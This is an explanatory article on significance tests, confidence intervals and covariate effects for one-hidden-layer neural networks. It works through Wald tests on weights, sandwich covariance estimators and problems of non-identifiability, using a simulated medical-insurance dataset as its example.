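# Significance tests, confidence intervals and covariate-effect plots for feedforward neural networks

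## What a regression table reports and what a fitted network lacks

A feedforward neural network turns input variables, which statisticians call covariates, into a prediction by passing them through one or more layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, with no loops. Such networks can predict better than a linear regression, but the usual software returns little beyond the predictions and a measure of their error. A linear regression comes with a table that gives each covariate's estimated effect and an indication of how easily chance could have produced it. Significance tests, confidence intervals and plots of covariate effects are attempts to provide similar information for neural networks.

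*Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (McInerney and Burke, 2026) uses a small dataset on medical charges as its running example, and the same data can illustrate what a regression table contains. Each of the 1,338 records describes the main beneficiary of a health insurance plan in the United States by age, sex, body mass index (BMI), number of dependants on the plan, smoking status and region. The outcome is the total medical expenses charged to the plan in a year, in thousands of dollars. The records are simulated from US Census Bureau demographic statistics, according to RDocumentation's *insurance* page, and the textbook publisher's page, Packt's *example predicting medical expenses using linear regression*, also calls the dataset simulated. Results on these data therefore illustrate the methods but are not evidence about actual medical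 costs.

### Reading the linear model's table

A linear regression predicts charges by multiplying each covariate by a number, its coefficient, and adding the results. McInerney and Burke report the coefficients, standard errors and p-values below. Each interval in the last column is calculated from their figures as the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Covariate | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
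|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −11.939 | 0.988 | < 0.001 | −13.88 to −10.00 |
| Age | 0.257 | 0.012 | < 0.001 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Sex (male) | −0.131 | 0.333 | 0.693 | −0.78 to 0.52 |
| BMI | 0.339 | 0.029 | < 0.001 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Children | 0.476 | 0.138 | < 0.001 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Smoker | 23.849 | 0.413 | < 0.001 | 23.04 to 24.66 |
| Region: north-west | −0.353 | 0.476 | 0.459 | −1.29 to 0.58 |
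| Region: south-east | −1.035 | 0.479 | 0.031 | −1.97 to −0.10 |
| Region: south-west | −0.960 | 0.478 | 0.045 | −1.90 to −0.02 |

Six variables take up eight rows because region needs three yes-or-no covariates, each of which compares one region with the north-east.

A coefficient is the change in predicted charges when its covariate rises by one unit and the others stay the same. One more year of age goes with $257 more in charges, one more child with $476, and smoking with $23,849. The intercept is the prediction for someone with zero on every covariate. No such person exists, so the intercept serves only as the starting point of the sum. For a 40-year-old non-smoking woman in the north-east with a BMI of 30 and no children, the model predicts charges of about $8,500. If she smoked, it would predict about $32,400.

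Another 1,338 records from the same source would give slightly different coefficients. The standard error estimates how much a coefficient varies from one such sample to the next. The coefficient for age is about 21 times its standard error, but the one for sex is less than half its standard error, so the $131 gap between men and women could easily be due to chance in sampling.

The p-value turns this comparison into a probability. It is calculated under a null hypothesis, the assumption that an effect is absent, which here means that the true coefficient for sex is zero. If the null hypothesis and the rest of the model are true, the p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one in the table. For sex it is 0.693, so if there were no true difference between men and women, about 69% of samples would still show a gap of $131 or more in either direction. In a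 5% test, an effect is "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. The effects of age, BMI, children, smoking and two of the regional covariates are significant at this level.

A confidence interval gives a range of values for the effect. For age it runs from about $233 to $281 a year. For sex it runs from $784 less for men to $522 more, a range that includes zero, consistent with the large p-value.

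Statisticians judge such procedures by how they behave over many samples. The type I error rate is how often a test declares an effect when there is none. If region had no bearing on charges, a 5% test on the south-west coefficient should reject in one sample out of twenty. Power is how often a test detects an effect that exists. If each child added $476 and the standard error were $138, a 5% test would find the effect in about 93% of samples; if each child added half as much, it would do so in about 41%. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval. Researchers can't measure these rates on a single real dataset, because they don't know its true effects. They therefore generate many artificial datasets from a rule they choose, run the procedure on each, and count how often the test rejects or the interval contains the true value.

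People often misread these statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the same misunderstandings among students, researchers and professionals, including those with advanced statistical training. One common error would be to read the 0.693 for sex as a 69% probability that men and women have equal charges. Another is to assume that a significant effect is large, although with enough records a test can detect an effect of a few dollars.

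### What the network gains and what it lacks

McInerney and Burke also fitted a small neural network to the insurance data and compared its predictions with those of the linear model. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other four. The root mean squared error, a typical size of the prediction error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 6.107 (about $6,100) for the linear model and 4.634 for the network, about 24% lower. The standard errors of the two figures (0.146 and 0.144) are small compared with the difference. The network also did better than a generalised additive model, a regression that fits a smooth curve for each covariate instead of a straight line and adds up the curves.

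The network has one hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output. With $p$ covariates and $q$ hidden nodes, it computes the prediction for record $i$ in two steps. Each hidden node $k$ first produces a value $h_{ik}$:

$$
h_{ik}=\phi_h\big(\omega_{0k}+\omega_{1k}x_{i1}+\dots+\omega_{pk}x_{ip}\big).
$$

The output node then combines these values into the prediction:

$$
\mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)=\phi_o\big(\gamma_0+\gamma_1h_{i1}+\dots+\gamma_qh_{iq}\big).
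$$

Hidden node $k$ multiplies each covariate value $x_{ij}$ by a weight $\omega_{jk}$, adds the products and an intercept $\omega_{0k}$, and applies the function $\phi_h$ to the sum. Often $\phi_h$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The output node then multiplies each hidden node's result by a weight $\gamma_k$, adds the products and an intercept $\gamma_0$, and applies $\phi_o$. For a continuous outcome such as charges, $\phi_o$ typically leaves this sum unchanged; for a yes-or-no outcome, it is typically another logistic function, so that the output is a probability. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and intercepts. If $\phi_h$ were a straight line, the formula for charges would reduce to a linear regression. The bend in $\phi_h$ allows an effect to level off, or to differ between smokers and non-smokers.

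Each of the $q$ hidden nodes has $p$ weights and an intercept, and the output node has $q$ weights and an intercept, so the network has $(p+1)q+q+1=(p+2)q+1$ parameters. With the eight covariates of the insurance data and two hidden nodes, that is $10\times2+1=21$, compared with nine in the linear model. McInerney and Burke saw no further gain in accuracy from more than two hidden nodes.

None of the 21 numbers gives the change in dollars per year of age. Age enters the network through two weights, one for each hidden node. The effect of each weight depends on the hidden node's own weight at the output and on where the person falls along the S-shaped curve, which depends on BMI, smoking and every other covariate. An extra year of age can therefore add a different amount for each person. McInerney and Burke (2023) printed the fitted weights on a diagram of the network in *Feedforward neural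 networks as statistical models*, an earlier version of the work, and judged this display "not very useful" on its own.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls a model "elementwise representational" if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon under study. An analyst can draw conclusions directly from such a model's parameters, and those conclusions are as good as the modelling assumptions. Machine-learning models lack this property, so the analyst needs another way to use them to draw conclusions about the phenomenon.

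### Explanation and prediction

Neural network software has no standard table partly because statisticians disagree about what models are for. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume that an equation of a certain form generated the data, then estimate its parameters and interpret them. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function, such as a neural network, that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and thought this was a mistake.

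Breiman wrote that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and that they may be wrong if the model is a poor copy of nature. One of his examples was a study of faculty salaries that treated a significant coefficient for gender as strong evidence of discrimination, although the analysis had focused on the model rather than the problem. Standard tests of fit can miss a poor model. In Breiman's simulation with seven covariates, they did not reject a linear model until the departure from linearity was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by how closely its predictions match new outcomes, and by that standard the linear regression in the insurance table is weaker than the network. The table's p-values assume that charges are a straight-line sum of the covariates, and the network's lower error is evidence that they are not.

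However, good predictions do not show what each covariate contributes. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) distinguished between predicting new cases, estimating the underlying surface of average responses, and assigning significance to individual covariates. He argued that prediction is the easiest of the three. A poor estimator can predict nearly as well as a good one. For example, given 25 draws from a normal distribution, the median has 57% more expected squared error than the mean as an estimate of the distribution's centre, but only 2% more as a prediction of the next draw, because most of the prediction error comes from the new draw itself.

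Efron illustrated attribution with a study of 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer, that measured the activity of 6,033 genes. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on half of the men and misclassified one of the other 51. When Efron deleted the gene ranked as most important, the new forest made no errors. When he deleted all 348 genes that had contributed to the original forest, a forest using other genes also made no errors. Many genes carried a little information about the disease, and quite different sets of them predicted equally well, so the ranking could not serve as a significance test.

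That example is extreme, with about 59 covariates for every man, whereas the insurance network has about 64 records for every parameter. According to Efron, traditional estimation and attribution suit data with many more records than covariates, perhaps more than five to one. By that measure, a small network looks much more like a regression than like the algorithms he had in mind. Because of this similarity, McInerney and Burke expect classical theory to be useful for networks with one hidden layer and few nodes, but they make no such claim for large ones. Efron saw a hopeful trend in attempts to make the output of prediction algorithms resemble that of traditional methods, though he thought the work had barely begun.

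### Small networks in applied work

Networks of this size are common where researchers have modest tables of data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had applied both kinds of model to the same real data, covering 430 datasets. (Burke also co-wrote the insurance analysis.) Plain feedforward networks were used on 89% of the datasets. Depth was reported for only 64%, and of those, 70% had one hidden layer, 22% had two and 7% had three to five. The median dataset had 1,400 observations and seven covariates, close to the size of the insurance data.

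These shares come from studies that fit an additive model alongside a network. Researchers who do this probably have a data table of moderate size and some interest in interpretation, so the review cannot show how common shallow networks are in general, and it does not apply to the networks behind image or language systems. It does show that methods limited to one hidden layer would have plenty of users.

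The review by Doohan and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in accuracy for either networks or additive models. The original studies favored the network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and were unclear on nearly half. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more covariates, but this advantage narrowed over time. An additive model already provides a curve for each covariate, so there is little reason to choose a network when the two predict equally well. On the insurance data the network does predict better, so a table for it would be useful there.

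### Weights, fitted function and regression function

In a linear regression, a test on the coefficient for age is also a test on the prediction formula, since predictions ignore age exactly when the coefficient is zero. In a network, whether predictions ignore age generally depends on more than one weight. A test may concern the weights, the fitted function or the regression function.

A null hypothesis about the weights, which are the numbers on the connections, might state that both weights from age to the hidden nodes are zero. This hypothesis is about the true weights, which the fitted weights estimate, so it assumes that a network of the chosen size can reproduce the pattern in the population. If no such network can, the weights describe only the best available approximation, and Breiman's warning applies again. Predictions also determine the weights less closely than they determine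 regression coefficients, because swapping the two hidden nodes, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing any prediction.

The fitted function is the input-output function that the trained network computes. Anyone with the network can examine it exactly, for instance by changing a person's age and seeing how the prediction changes. The function will almost always depend at least slightly on every covariate, including sex, because training hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the dependence on sex would persist if the network were trained on a new sample.

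The regression function, which Efron calls the surface, is the true average response at each value of the covariates. It is unknown and does not depend on any fitted network. The null hypothesis that it does not vary with age when the other covariates are fixed is closest to what most readers of a regression table want to know. This hypothesis is also the hardest to test, because the network has to approximate the regression function well enough that its errors are not mistaken for effects.

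Published methods differ in which of these objects they address. Wald tests compare estimated weights with zero, relative to their estimated uncertainty. On the insurance network, they pick out broadly the same covariates as the linear table. Tests on slopes and on lost accuracy work with functions, so they do not depend on how the hidden nodes are labelled. Effect plots average the fitted function's predictions and may add a band for sampling uncertainty. Two methods can lead to different conclusions about age for the same network and data, without a mistake in either, because they test different hypotheses.

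## Testing a covariate through its weights

In the linear table, the p-value for age comes from comparing the coefficient with its standard error. A Wald test makes the same comparison for a network's weights, but age has a separate weight for every hidden node, so the test has to cover them all together. Training software doesn't report standard errors for these weights, but an analyst can obtain them by treating training as the estimation of a statistical model.

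### Training as maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability (for a continuous outcome, the probability density) of the observed outcomes under a model with those weights. McInerney and Burke assume that a continuous outcome such as charges follows a normal distribution around the network's prediction, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for everyone. For $n$ records with outcomes $y_i$, the logarithm of the likelihood is then

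$$
\log L(\theta)=-n\log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big)-\frac{R(\theta)}{2\sigma^2},\qquad R(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 .
$$

The weights enter the likelihood only through $R(\theta)$, the sum of squared prediction errors. A smaller sum gives a higher likelihood, so training the network to minimise squared error also gives maximum likelihood estimates of the weights under the normal assumption.

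For a yes-or-no outcome, $y_i$ is 1 or 0 and the network's output is a probability. The log-likelihood becomes

$$
\log L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log \mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\mathrm{NN}(x_i,\theta)\big)\Big].
$$

If the predicted probability of an event is 0.9 and the event happens, the record adds log 0.9, or −0.11, to the sum. If it doesn't happen, the record adds log 0.1, or −2.30. Ordinary machine-learning software minimises the negative of this sum, called cross-entropy, so it already does the estimation that the test needs.

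McInerney and Burke add a ridge penalty, which machine-learning researchers call weight decay, and maximise

$$
\ell(\theta)=\log L(\theta)-\lambda\lVert\tilde\theta\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ contains all the weights but none of the intercepts, $\lVert\tilde\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimates $\hat\theta$ maximise $\ell$. The penalty pulls weights towards zero, but its purpose here is to keep the calculations stable. McInerney and Burke set $\lambda$ to 0.01, citing Brian Ripley's 1994 recommendations of 0.0001 to 0.01 for squared error and 0.01 to 0.1 for cross-entropy. These values depend on how the objective is scaled, so a program that minimises the plain sum of squares needs a penalty of $2\sigma^2\lambda$ to arrive at the same weights.

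### From curvature to standard errors

If the log-likelihood drops sharply when one weight moves slightly away from its estimate, the data determine that weight precisely, and another sample would give a similar value. If the log-likelihood hardly changes, many values fit about equally well, and the estimate could easily have been different. The information matrix, $I_o(\hat\theta)$, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the estimates. It has one row and one column for each parameter, so it is 21 by 21 for the insurance network. Each entry is minus the second derivative of $\log L$ with respect to the corresponding two parameters, where $\log L$ excludes the penalty.

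In the absence of a penalty, the inverse of this matrix estimates the covariance matrix of the weights. Its diagonal holds the squared standard errors, and the other entries show how the errors in different weights move together. The same recipe gives the usual standard errors in a linear regression. With a penalty, McInerney and Burke use

$$
\hat\Sigma=\big(I_o(\hat\theta)+2\lambda I\big)^{-1}\,I_o(\hat\theta)\,\big(I_o(\hat\theta)+2\lambda I\big)^{-1},
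$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Statisticians call this form a sandwich, because the same matrix stands on both sides of another. The outer matrices contain the curvature of the penalised objective, to which a penalty of $\lambda\omega^2$ contributes $2\lambda$. The middle matrix contains only the information in the data, since the penalty does not vary from one sample to the next. (The formula adds $2\lambda$ for the intercepts too, although the objective does not penalise them. With a small $\lambda$ this should matter little.)

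In a model with a single weight and information of 25, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$ without a penalty and 0.200 with a penalty of 0.01. If the information is only 0.02, the same penalty halves the standard error from 7.07 to 3.54. It also halves the estimate, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error stays the same. The penalty therefore limits the size of estimates and standard errors for weights that the data barely determine, but it adds no evidence about those weights.

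### Testing one weight

For a single parameter $\theta_j$, the null hypothesis is $\theta_j=0$. The test statistic is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error:

$$
\frac{\hat\theta_j^2}{\hat\Sigma_{jj}},
$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{jj}$ is the $j$th diagonal entry of $\hat\Sigma$. In large samples and under the null hypothesis, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A 5% test rejects when the statistic exceeds 3.84, the square of the familiar 1.96.

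A significance test on a single weight concerns only one connection in the network. A covariate is certain to have no effect on the predictions only if all its weights to the hidden layer are zero. Declaring a covariate relevant whenever any of these weights is significant produces too many false positives. If two weights are truly zero and their estimation errors are independent, at least one of the two tests rejects at the 5% level in 9.75% of samples.

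### Testing all the weights of a covariate

The joint test treats the weights of covariate $j$ as one vector, $\omega_j=(\omega_{j1},\dots,\omega_{jq})^T$, with one entry for each of the $q$ hidden nodes. The null hypothesis is that every entry is zero. The statistic is

$$
W_j=\hat\omega_j^T\,\hat\Sigma_{\omega_j}^{-1}\,\hat\omega_j,\qquad \hat\Sigma_{\omega_j}=S\hat\Sigma S^T .
$$

The matrix $S$ has $q$ rows and one column per parameter, and each row contains a single 1 that picks out one of the covariate's weights. Multiplying the full covariance matrix by $S$ on the left and $S^T$ on the right extracts the $q\times q$ block for those weights. The superscript $T$ denotes the transpose, which turns columns into rows. $W_j$ measures how far the estimates lie from zero, in units that reflect both their standard errors and the correlations between them.

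Without a penalty, $W_j$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom in large samples if the null hypothesis is true. For two hidden nodes the 5% threshold is 5.99. With a penalty, the weights are not entirely free to vary, and McInerney and Burke replace $q$ by an effective number of parameters:

$$
\tilde q=\mathrm{tr}(SAS^T),\qquad A=\big(I_o(\hat\theta)+2\lambda I\big)^{-1}I_o(\hat\theta).
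$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A weight that the data determine well contributes almost 1 to this sum, and a weight that the penalty holds near zero contributes much less. In the single-weight model, the contribution is 0.999 when the information is 25 and 0.5 when it is 0.02. When $\lambda$ is small relative to the information, $\tilde q$ is close to $q$.

This correction is harmless only when it is small, and it is large when the data contain little information about a weight. With 0.5 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold falls from 3.84 to about 2.42. But the penalty has not changed the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so under the normal approximation a joint test of that one weight would reject a true null hypothesis about 12% of the time.

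### An effect that the single tests miss

Suppose a covariate's weights to two hidden nodes have estimates of 0.30 and −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.9. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives $z_1=1.5$ and $z_2=-1$. Both are smaller than 1.96 in absolute value, so neither weight is significant at the 5% level.

For two weights with correlation $\rho$, and ignoring the penalty, the joint statistic reduces to

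$$
W=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2-2\rho z_1z_2}{1-\rho^2}
=\frac{2.25+1+2.7}{0.19}\approx 31.3 .
$$

This is more than five times the threshold of 5.99, and the p-value is about 0.00000016.

The correlation explains the contrast. A value of 0.9 means that samples which push one estimate up nearly always push the other up too. Chance could easily make both weights too high or both too low, but it would rarely make one positive and the other negative, as they are here. The difference between the estimates is 0.50, and its standard error is

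$$
\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2-2(0.9)(0.2)(0.2)}\approx 0.089,
$$

so the difference lies about 5.6 standard errors from zero. The sum of the estimates is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.39, which is no evidence of anything. Squaring the two ratios and adding them gives 31.3 again. Nearly all the evidence is in the difference, and neither single test examines it.

The result depends on the correlation between the errors and the signs of the estimates. If the errors were uncorrelated, $W$ would be 3.25. If the correlation were still 0.9 but both estimates were positive, at 0.30 and 0.20, $W$ would be 2.89. Both values are well below 5.99.

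Correlations of this kind arise easily in a network. Suppose two hidden nodes respond to similar combinations of covariates, and their output weights are equal in size but opposite in sign. Adding the same amount to the weights from age to both nodes changes the nodes by similar amounts, and the changes nearly cancel at the output. The predictions therefore depend little on the sum of these two age weights and much more on their difference.

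The joint test can also fail to reject when a single test does. $W$ is never smaller than the largest squared ratio among the covariate's weights, but its threshold is higher. If one of two weights has a ratio of 2.1 and the other adds nothing, $W$ is 4.41, which exceeds the single-test threshold of 3.84 but not the joint threshold of 5.99.

### The insurance network

McInerney and Burke applied both tests to the network with two hidden nodes. They first rescaled charges and the numeric covariates to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and coded the categories as zeros and ones. In the table below, one asterisk marks a single-weight test with a p-value below 0.05, two mark a p-value below 0.01, and three mark a p-value below 0.001. The last column repeats the p-values of the linear model.

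| Covariate | Weight to node 1 | Weight to node 2 | Joint p-value | Linear model p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.65\*\*\* | 0.06 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Sex (male) | −0.11\* | 0.06 | 0.101 | 0.693 |
| BMI | 0.02 | 3.49\*\*\* | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Children | 0.12\*\*\* | −0.22 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Smoker | 1.78\*\*\* | 14.54\*\*\* | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Region: north-west | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.415 | 0.459 |
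| Region: south-east | −0.16\* | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| Region: south-west | −0.22\*\* | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.045 |

Age, BMI, children, smoking and the south-west covariate are significant at the 5% level in the joint test. The same covariates are significant in the linear model, along with the south-east covariate.

The single weights would be a poor guide to these results. BMI has almost no connection to node 1, but its weight to node 2 is large and highly significant. Age shows the opposite pattern. The weight from children to node 2 is larger in magnitude than the weight to node 1, but only the weight to node 1 is significant. The asterisks imply that the standard error is below about 0.04 for the weight to node 1 and above about 0.11 for the weight to node 2. Sex and the south-east each have one weight that is significant at 5%, so selecting covariates by their single weights would include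 both, although the joint test does not reject for either.

The weights also don't give effects in dollars. The 0.65 for age means only that a person one standard deviation older has a sum 0.65 higher going into node 1. A joint p-value doesn't even give the direction of an effect, since a covariate's weights can differ in sign, as the weights for children do.

The p-value for sex may have fallen from 0.693 to 0.101 for at least two reasons. The linear test can detect only a constant gap in charges between men and women, while the joint test can also detect a gap that varies with age or smoking. The network also predicts charges more accurately, leaving less unexplained variation, which generally makes standard errors smaller. Neither p-value is strong evidence of an effect.

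The disagreement over the south-east is also slight. If none of the covariates mattered and the eight tests were independent, at least one would reject at the 5% level in about 34% of samples. The Bonferroni method guards against such false positives by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00625. Age, BMI, children and smoking are significant at that level in both models, and no regional covariate is in either. Neither table reports a test of region as a whole, but one could be done by applying the joint formula to a single vector of the three regional covariates' six weights.

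The two lists are similar, but that does not show how often the test gives a wrong result. In simulations by McInerney and Burke, the error rate depended heavily on the size of the hidden layer.

### The interpretnn package

McInerney and Burke provide the method in the R package interpretnn. It works on a network that the user has already trained, and its website lists nnet, neuralnet, keras, ANN and torch as supported R packages. A summary command prints each covariate's estimated effect and joint Wald test. Other commands plot effect curves with confidence bands and draw a diagram of the network that highlights significant weights.

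The package's code in *R/interpretnn.R* returns the weights, the log-likelihood, the estimated effects with their standard errors, both kinds of Wald test, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. The code handles continuous and binary outcomes, and its comments list support for outcomes with several categories as future work.

The covariance formula uses the value of $\lambda$ from training, which the package cannot always retrieve. For nnet, it reads the weight decay setting. For ANN, it sets $\lambda$ to zero because the developers found no way to retrieve the penalty from the fitted object, so the standard errors do not account for any penalty used in training. The package is still a development version, numbered 0.0.0.9000 in its listing, *andrew-mcinerney/statnn* (2024).

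### White's theorem and a different sandwich

The theory is much older than the package. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the procedures for training networks are inherently statistical techniques, so statistical theory can reveal their strengths and weaknesses. La Rocca and Perna (2015), in *Model Selection for Neural Network Models*, restate White's central result for testing weights. As the sample grows, the estimated weights approach the vector $\theta^*$ that minimises the expected loss in the population, and their errors become normally distributed:

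$$
\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\to N\big(0,\;H^{-1}GH^{-1}\big).
$$

$H$ is the expected matrix of second derivatives of the loss for one record. $G$ is the expected outer product of the loss's gradient with itself, and it measures how much the gradient varies between records. The theorem requires that there be a unique best weight vector, that it lie in the interior of the permitted range, and that both matrices be invertible.

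White's formula is also a sandwich, but it serves a different purpose from McInerney and Burke's, which corrects for the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, their formula reduces to the inverse of the information matrix, which relies on the assumed distribution of the outcomes. White's $G$ is computed from the observed errors, so it can allow for noise that is larger for some people than for others. If charges vary more among smokers than among non-smokers, for instance, the inverse information matrix can give the wrong standard errors even when the network has the right shape.

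Rivals and Personnaz (2004) set out the limits of this protection in *No Free Lunch with the Sandwich*. If no choice of weights reproduces the regression function, White's estimator converges to the correct covariance only when the records are independent draws from one population. It can fail when an experimenter fixes the covariate values in advance. In one example, Rivals and Personnaz fitted a line through the origin to data with a constant mean, at evenly spaced inputs. The true scaled variance approached 1.00, but White's estimate approached 2.00.

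They also fitted a network with a single neuron to 100 simulated observations from a curve that it could not reproduce. When the inputs were random, White's sandwich estimator was on average close to the true variance of the predictions, unlike a simpler formula that assumes the model is correct. But the sandwich estimates varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation almost twice their mean. When the model was correct but there were only ten observations, they were substantially too small. Switching to the sandwich estimator would therefore reduce the risk of error from a wrong model but add the risk of an unreliable variance estimate, particularly in small samples.

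Other researchers used such tests mainly to choose a network. Anders and Korn (1996), in *Model selection in neural networks*, compared five strategies that drew on hypothesis tests, information criteria and cross-validation, and reported promising simulation results. *Statistically Based Weight Pruning in Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2012) describes an algorithm that uses Wald and t statistics to decide which connections to remove. La Rocca and Perna warn that focusing on single weights can mislead, partly because networks with different structures can predict equally well. In an earlier version of their paper, McInerney and Burke credit White with discussing the joint test and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had used it in practice.

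### What the p-values assume

The p-values in the insurance table are valid only if a network with two hidden nodes can reproduce the regression function, and if charges vary around it independently, with constant variance. The analyst must also choose the number of hidden nodes in a way that does not distort the tests. McInerney and Burke selected two hidden nodes by cross-validation on the same 1,338 records that they then used for the tests, but they computed the p-values as if they had fixed the number in advance. La Rocca and Perna call this kind of reuse data snooping and warn that it can make chance patterns look like findings.

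Training must also reach the best weights. The log-likelihood of a network can have several peaks, and the search may stop at a lower one. In their simulations, McInerney and Burke trained each network from ten random starting points to improve the chances of finding the highest peak. Machine learning practitioners often stop training early, before the fit stops improving, to avoid overfitting. The resulting weights do not maximise the objective, so the formulas above do not apply to them.

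The normal and chi-squared distributions are approximations for large samples. There is no general rule for how many records are enough, because it depends on the number of weights and how clearly the data determine them. Widening the hidden layer would quickly reduce the insurance network's ratio of records to parameters.

Finally, the weights must be identifiable, meaning that different weights give different functions. Strictly, they never are, because an analyst can swap hidden nodes, or reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of a logistic node, including its intercept, and adjust the output intercept to compensate. A network with $q$ hidden nodes has $2^q\,q!$ equivalent versions of this kind, or eight when $q=2$. The joint test gives the same answer for each version. For a single-weight test, the versions differ only in which node carries which label, although McInerney and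 Burke had to align the nodes and signs before comparing weights across simulated samples. A redundant hidden node causes a more serious problem, because whole ranges of weights then give the same predictions and the information matrix may have no inverse.

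## How redundant hidden nodes make weight tests fail

In a linear regression, different coefficients always give different predictions, unless one covariate is an exact linear combination of the others. Each coefficient therefore has a single best value and a meaningful standard error. A neural network's weights are never identifiable in this way, because different weights can give the same predictions. Some of this ambiguity does not affect a Wald test, but the test can fail when the network has redundant hidden nodes, which can be removed without changing the function. In one simulation where a hidden node was close to redundant, an irrelevant covariate tested as significant in nearly half of the samples.

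### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Reordering the hidden nodes leaves the predictions the same, and so does reversing the signs of a node's weights with a matching change to the output intercept. The sign change works because $\phi(-z)=1-\phi(z)$ for the logistic function, which gives

$$
\gamma_0+\gamma_k\phi(z)=(\gamma_0+\gamma_k)-\gamma_k\phi(-z).
$$

A network with $q$ hidden nodes has $2^q\,q!$ equivalent weight vectors, which is 8 for two nodes, 384 for four and 46,080 for six. These vectors are isolated points, so a small change to the weights at any of them changes the function, and the log-likelihood has a proper peak there.

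A redundant node produces a continuous range of equivalent weights instead. McInerney and Burke list three conditions, which they take from a 1992 paper by Héctor Sussmann. Any one of them makes a node redundant:

- A node's output weight $\gamma_k$ is zero. Its incoming weights can then take any values.
- Two nodes have weighted sums that are equal for every record, or equal apart from their sign. The predictions then depend on the two output weights only through their sum or difference.
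- A node's weighted sum is the same for every record. The node then acts as a second output intercept.

If none of these conditions holds, Sussmann proved, sign changes and reorderings are the only ambiguity left.

*Asymptotics for Regression Models Under Loss of Identifiability* (Rynkiewicz, 2013) gives an example of two hidden nodes fitted to a function that needs only one. Suppose the true function is $3\tanh(x)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Both nodes can compute $\tanh(x)$, with output weights of 1 and 2, 10 and −7, or any other pair that adds up to 3. The expected log-likelihood is the same for all these pairs, so the data contain no information about which pair to choose, and the information matrix has no inverse.

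### A test that fails under its own null hypothesis

The same thing can happen when a covariate has no effect. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, work through a network with one covariate and one hidden node:

$$
f(x)=\gamma+\delta\,\phi(\alpha+\beta x).
$$

The information matrix is the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^T$, up to a factor for the noise variance, where $\nabla f$ contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$:

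$$
\nabla f=\big(\delta m_2,\;\; \delta m_2x,\;\; 1,\;\; m_1\big),\qquad m_1=\phi(\alpha+\beta x),\quad m_2=\phi'(\alpha+\beta x).
$$

When the slope $\beta$ is zero, $m_1$ and $m_2$ do not depend on $x$. The derivatives with respect to $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are then constants, so a small change in any of these parameters shifts every prediction by the same amount. The data can determine at most two quantities, a level and a slope, but the network has four parameters, so the information matrix is singular and has no inverse.

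A Wald test of $\beta=0$ requires a matrix to be invertible when $\beta=0$. In a real sample the estimate of $\beta$ is never exactly zero, so software can usually invert the estimated matrix and print a p-value. The software does not warn the user that the chi-squared distribution behind the p-value is no longer justified. Even if $\beta$ is not zero, $x$ has no effect on predictions when $\delta=0$.

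Logistic regression, $\phi(\alpha+\beta x)$, does not have this problem. Its derivatives are $m_2$ and $m_2x$, which remain distinct at $\beta=0$ as long as $x$ varies.

With several covariates, the test can still work if no hidden node becomes redundant when the tested covariate's weights are zero. For example, if sex has no effect in the insurance network, both hidden nodes still depend on age, BMI and smoking, and the information matrix can remain invertible. Under the hypothesis that no covariate has an effect, however, every hidden node is constant and the matrix is always singular. The Wald method therefore cannot provide a network with the overall test that regression tables often include.

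### Why networks lack identifiability

Chatterjee and Sudijono also proved two theorems that connect this defect with what networks can learn. They concern the best fit to a whole population, so sampling error and training are not involved. Predicting the average outcome for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the outcome's variance, and a model has learned something if its error is lower than that.

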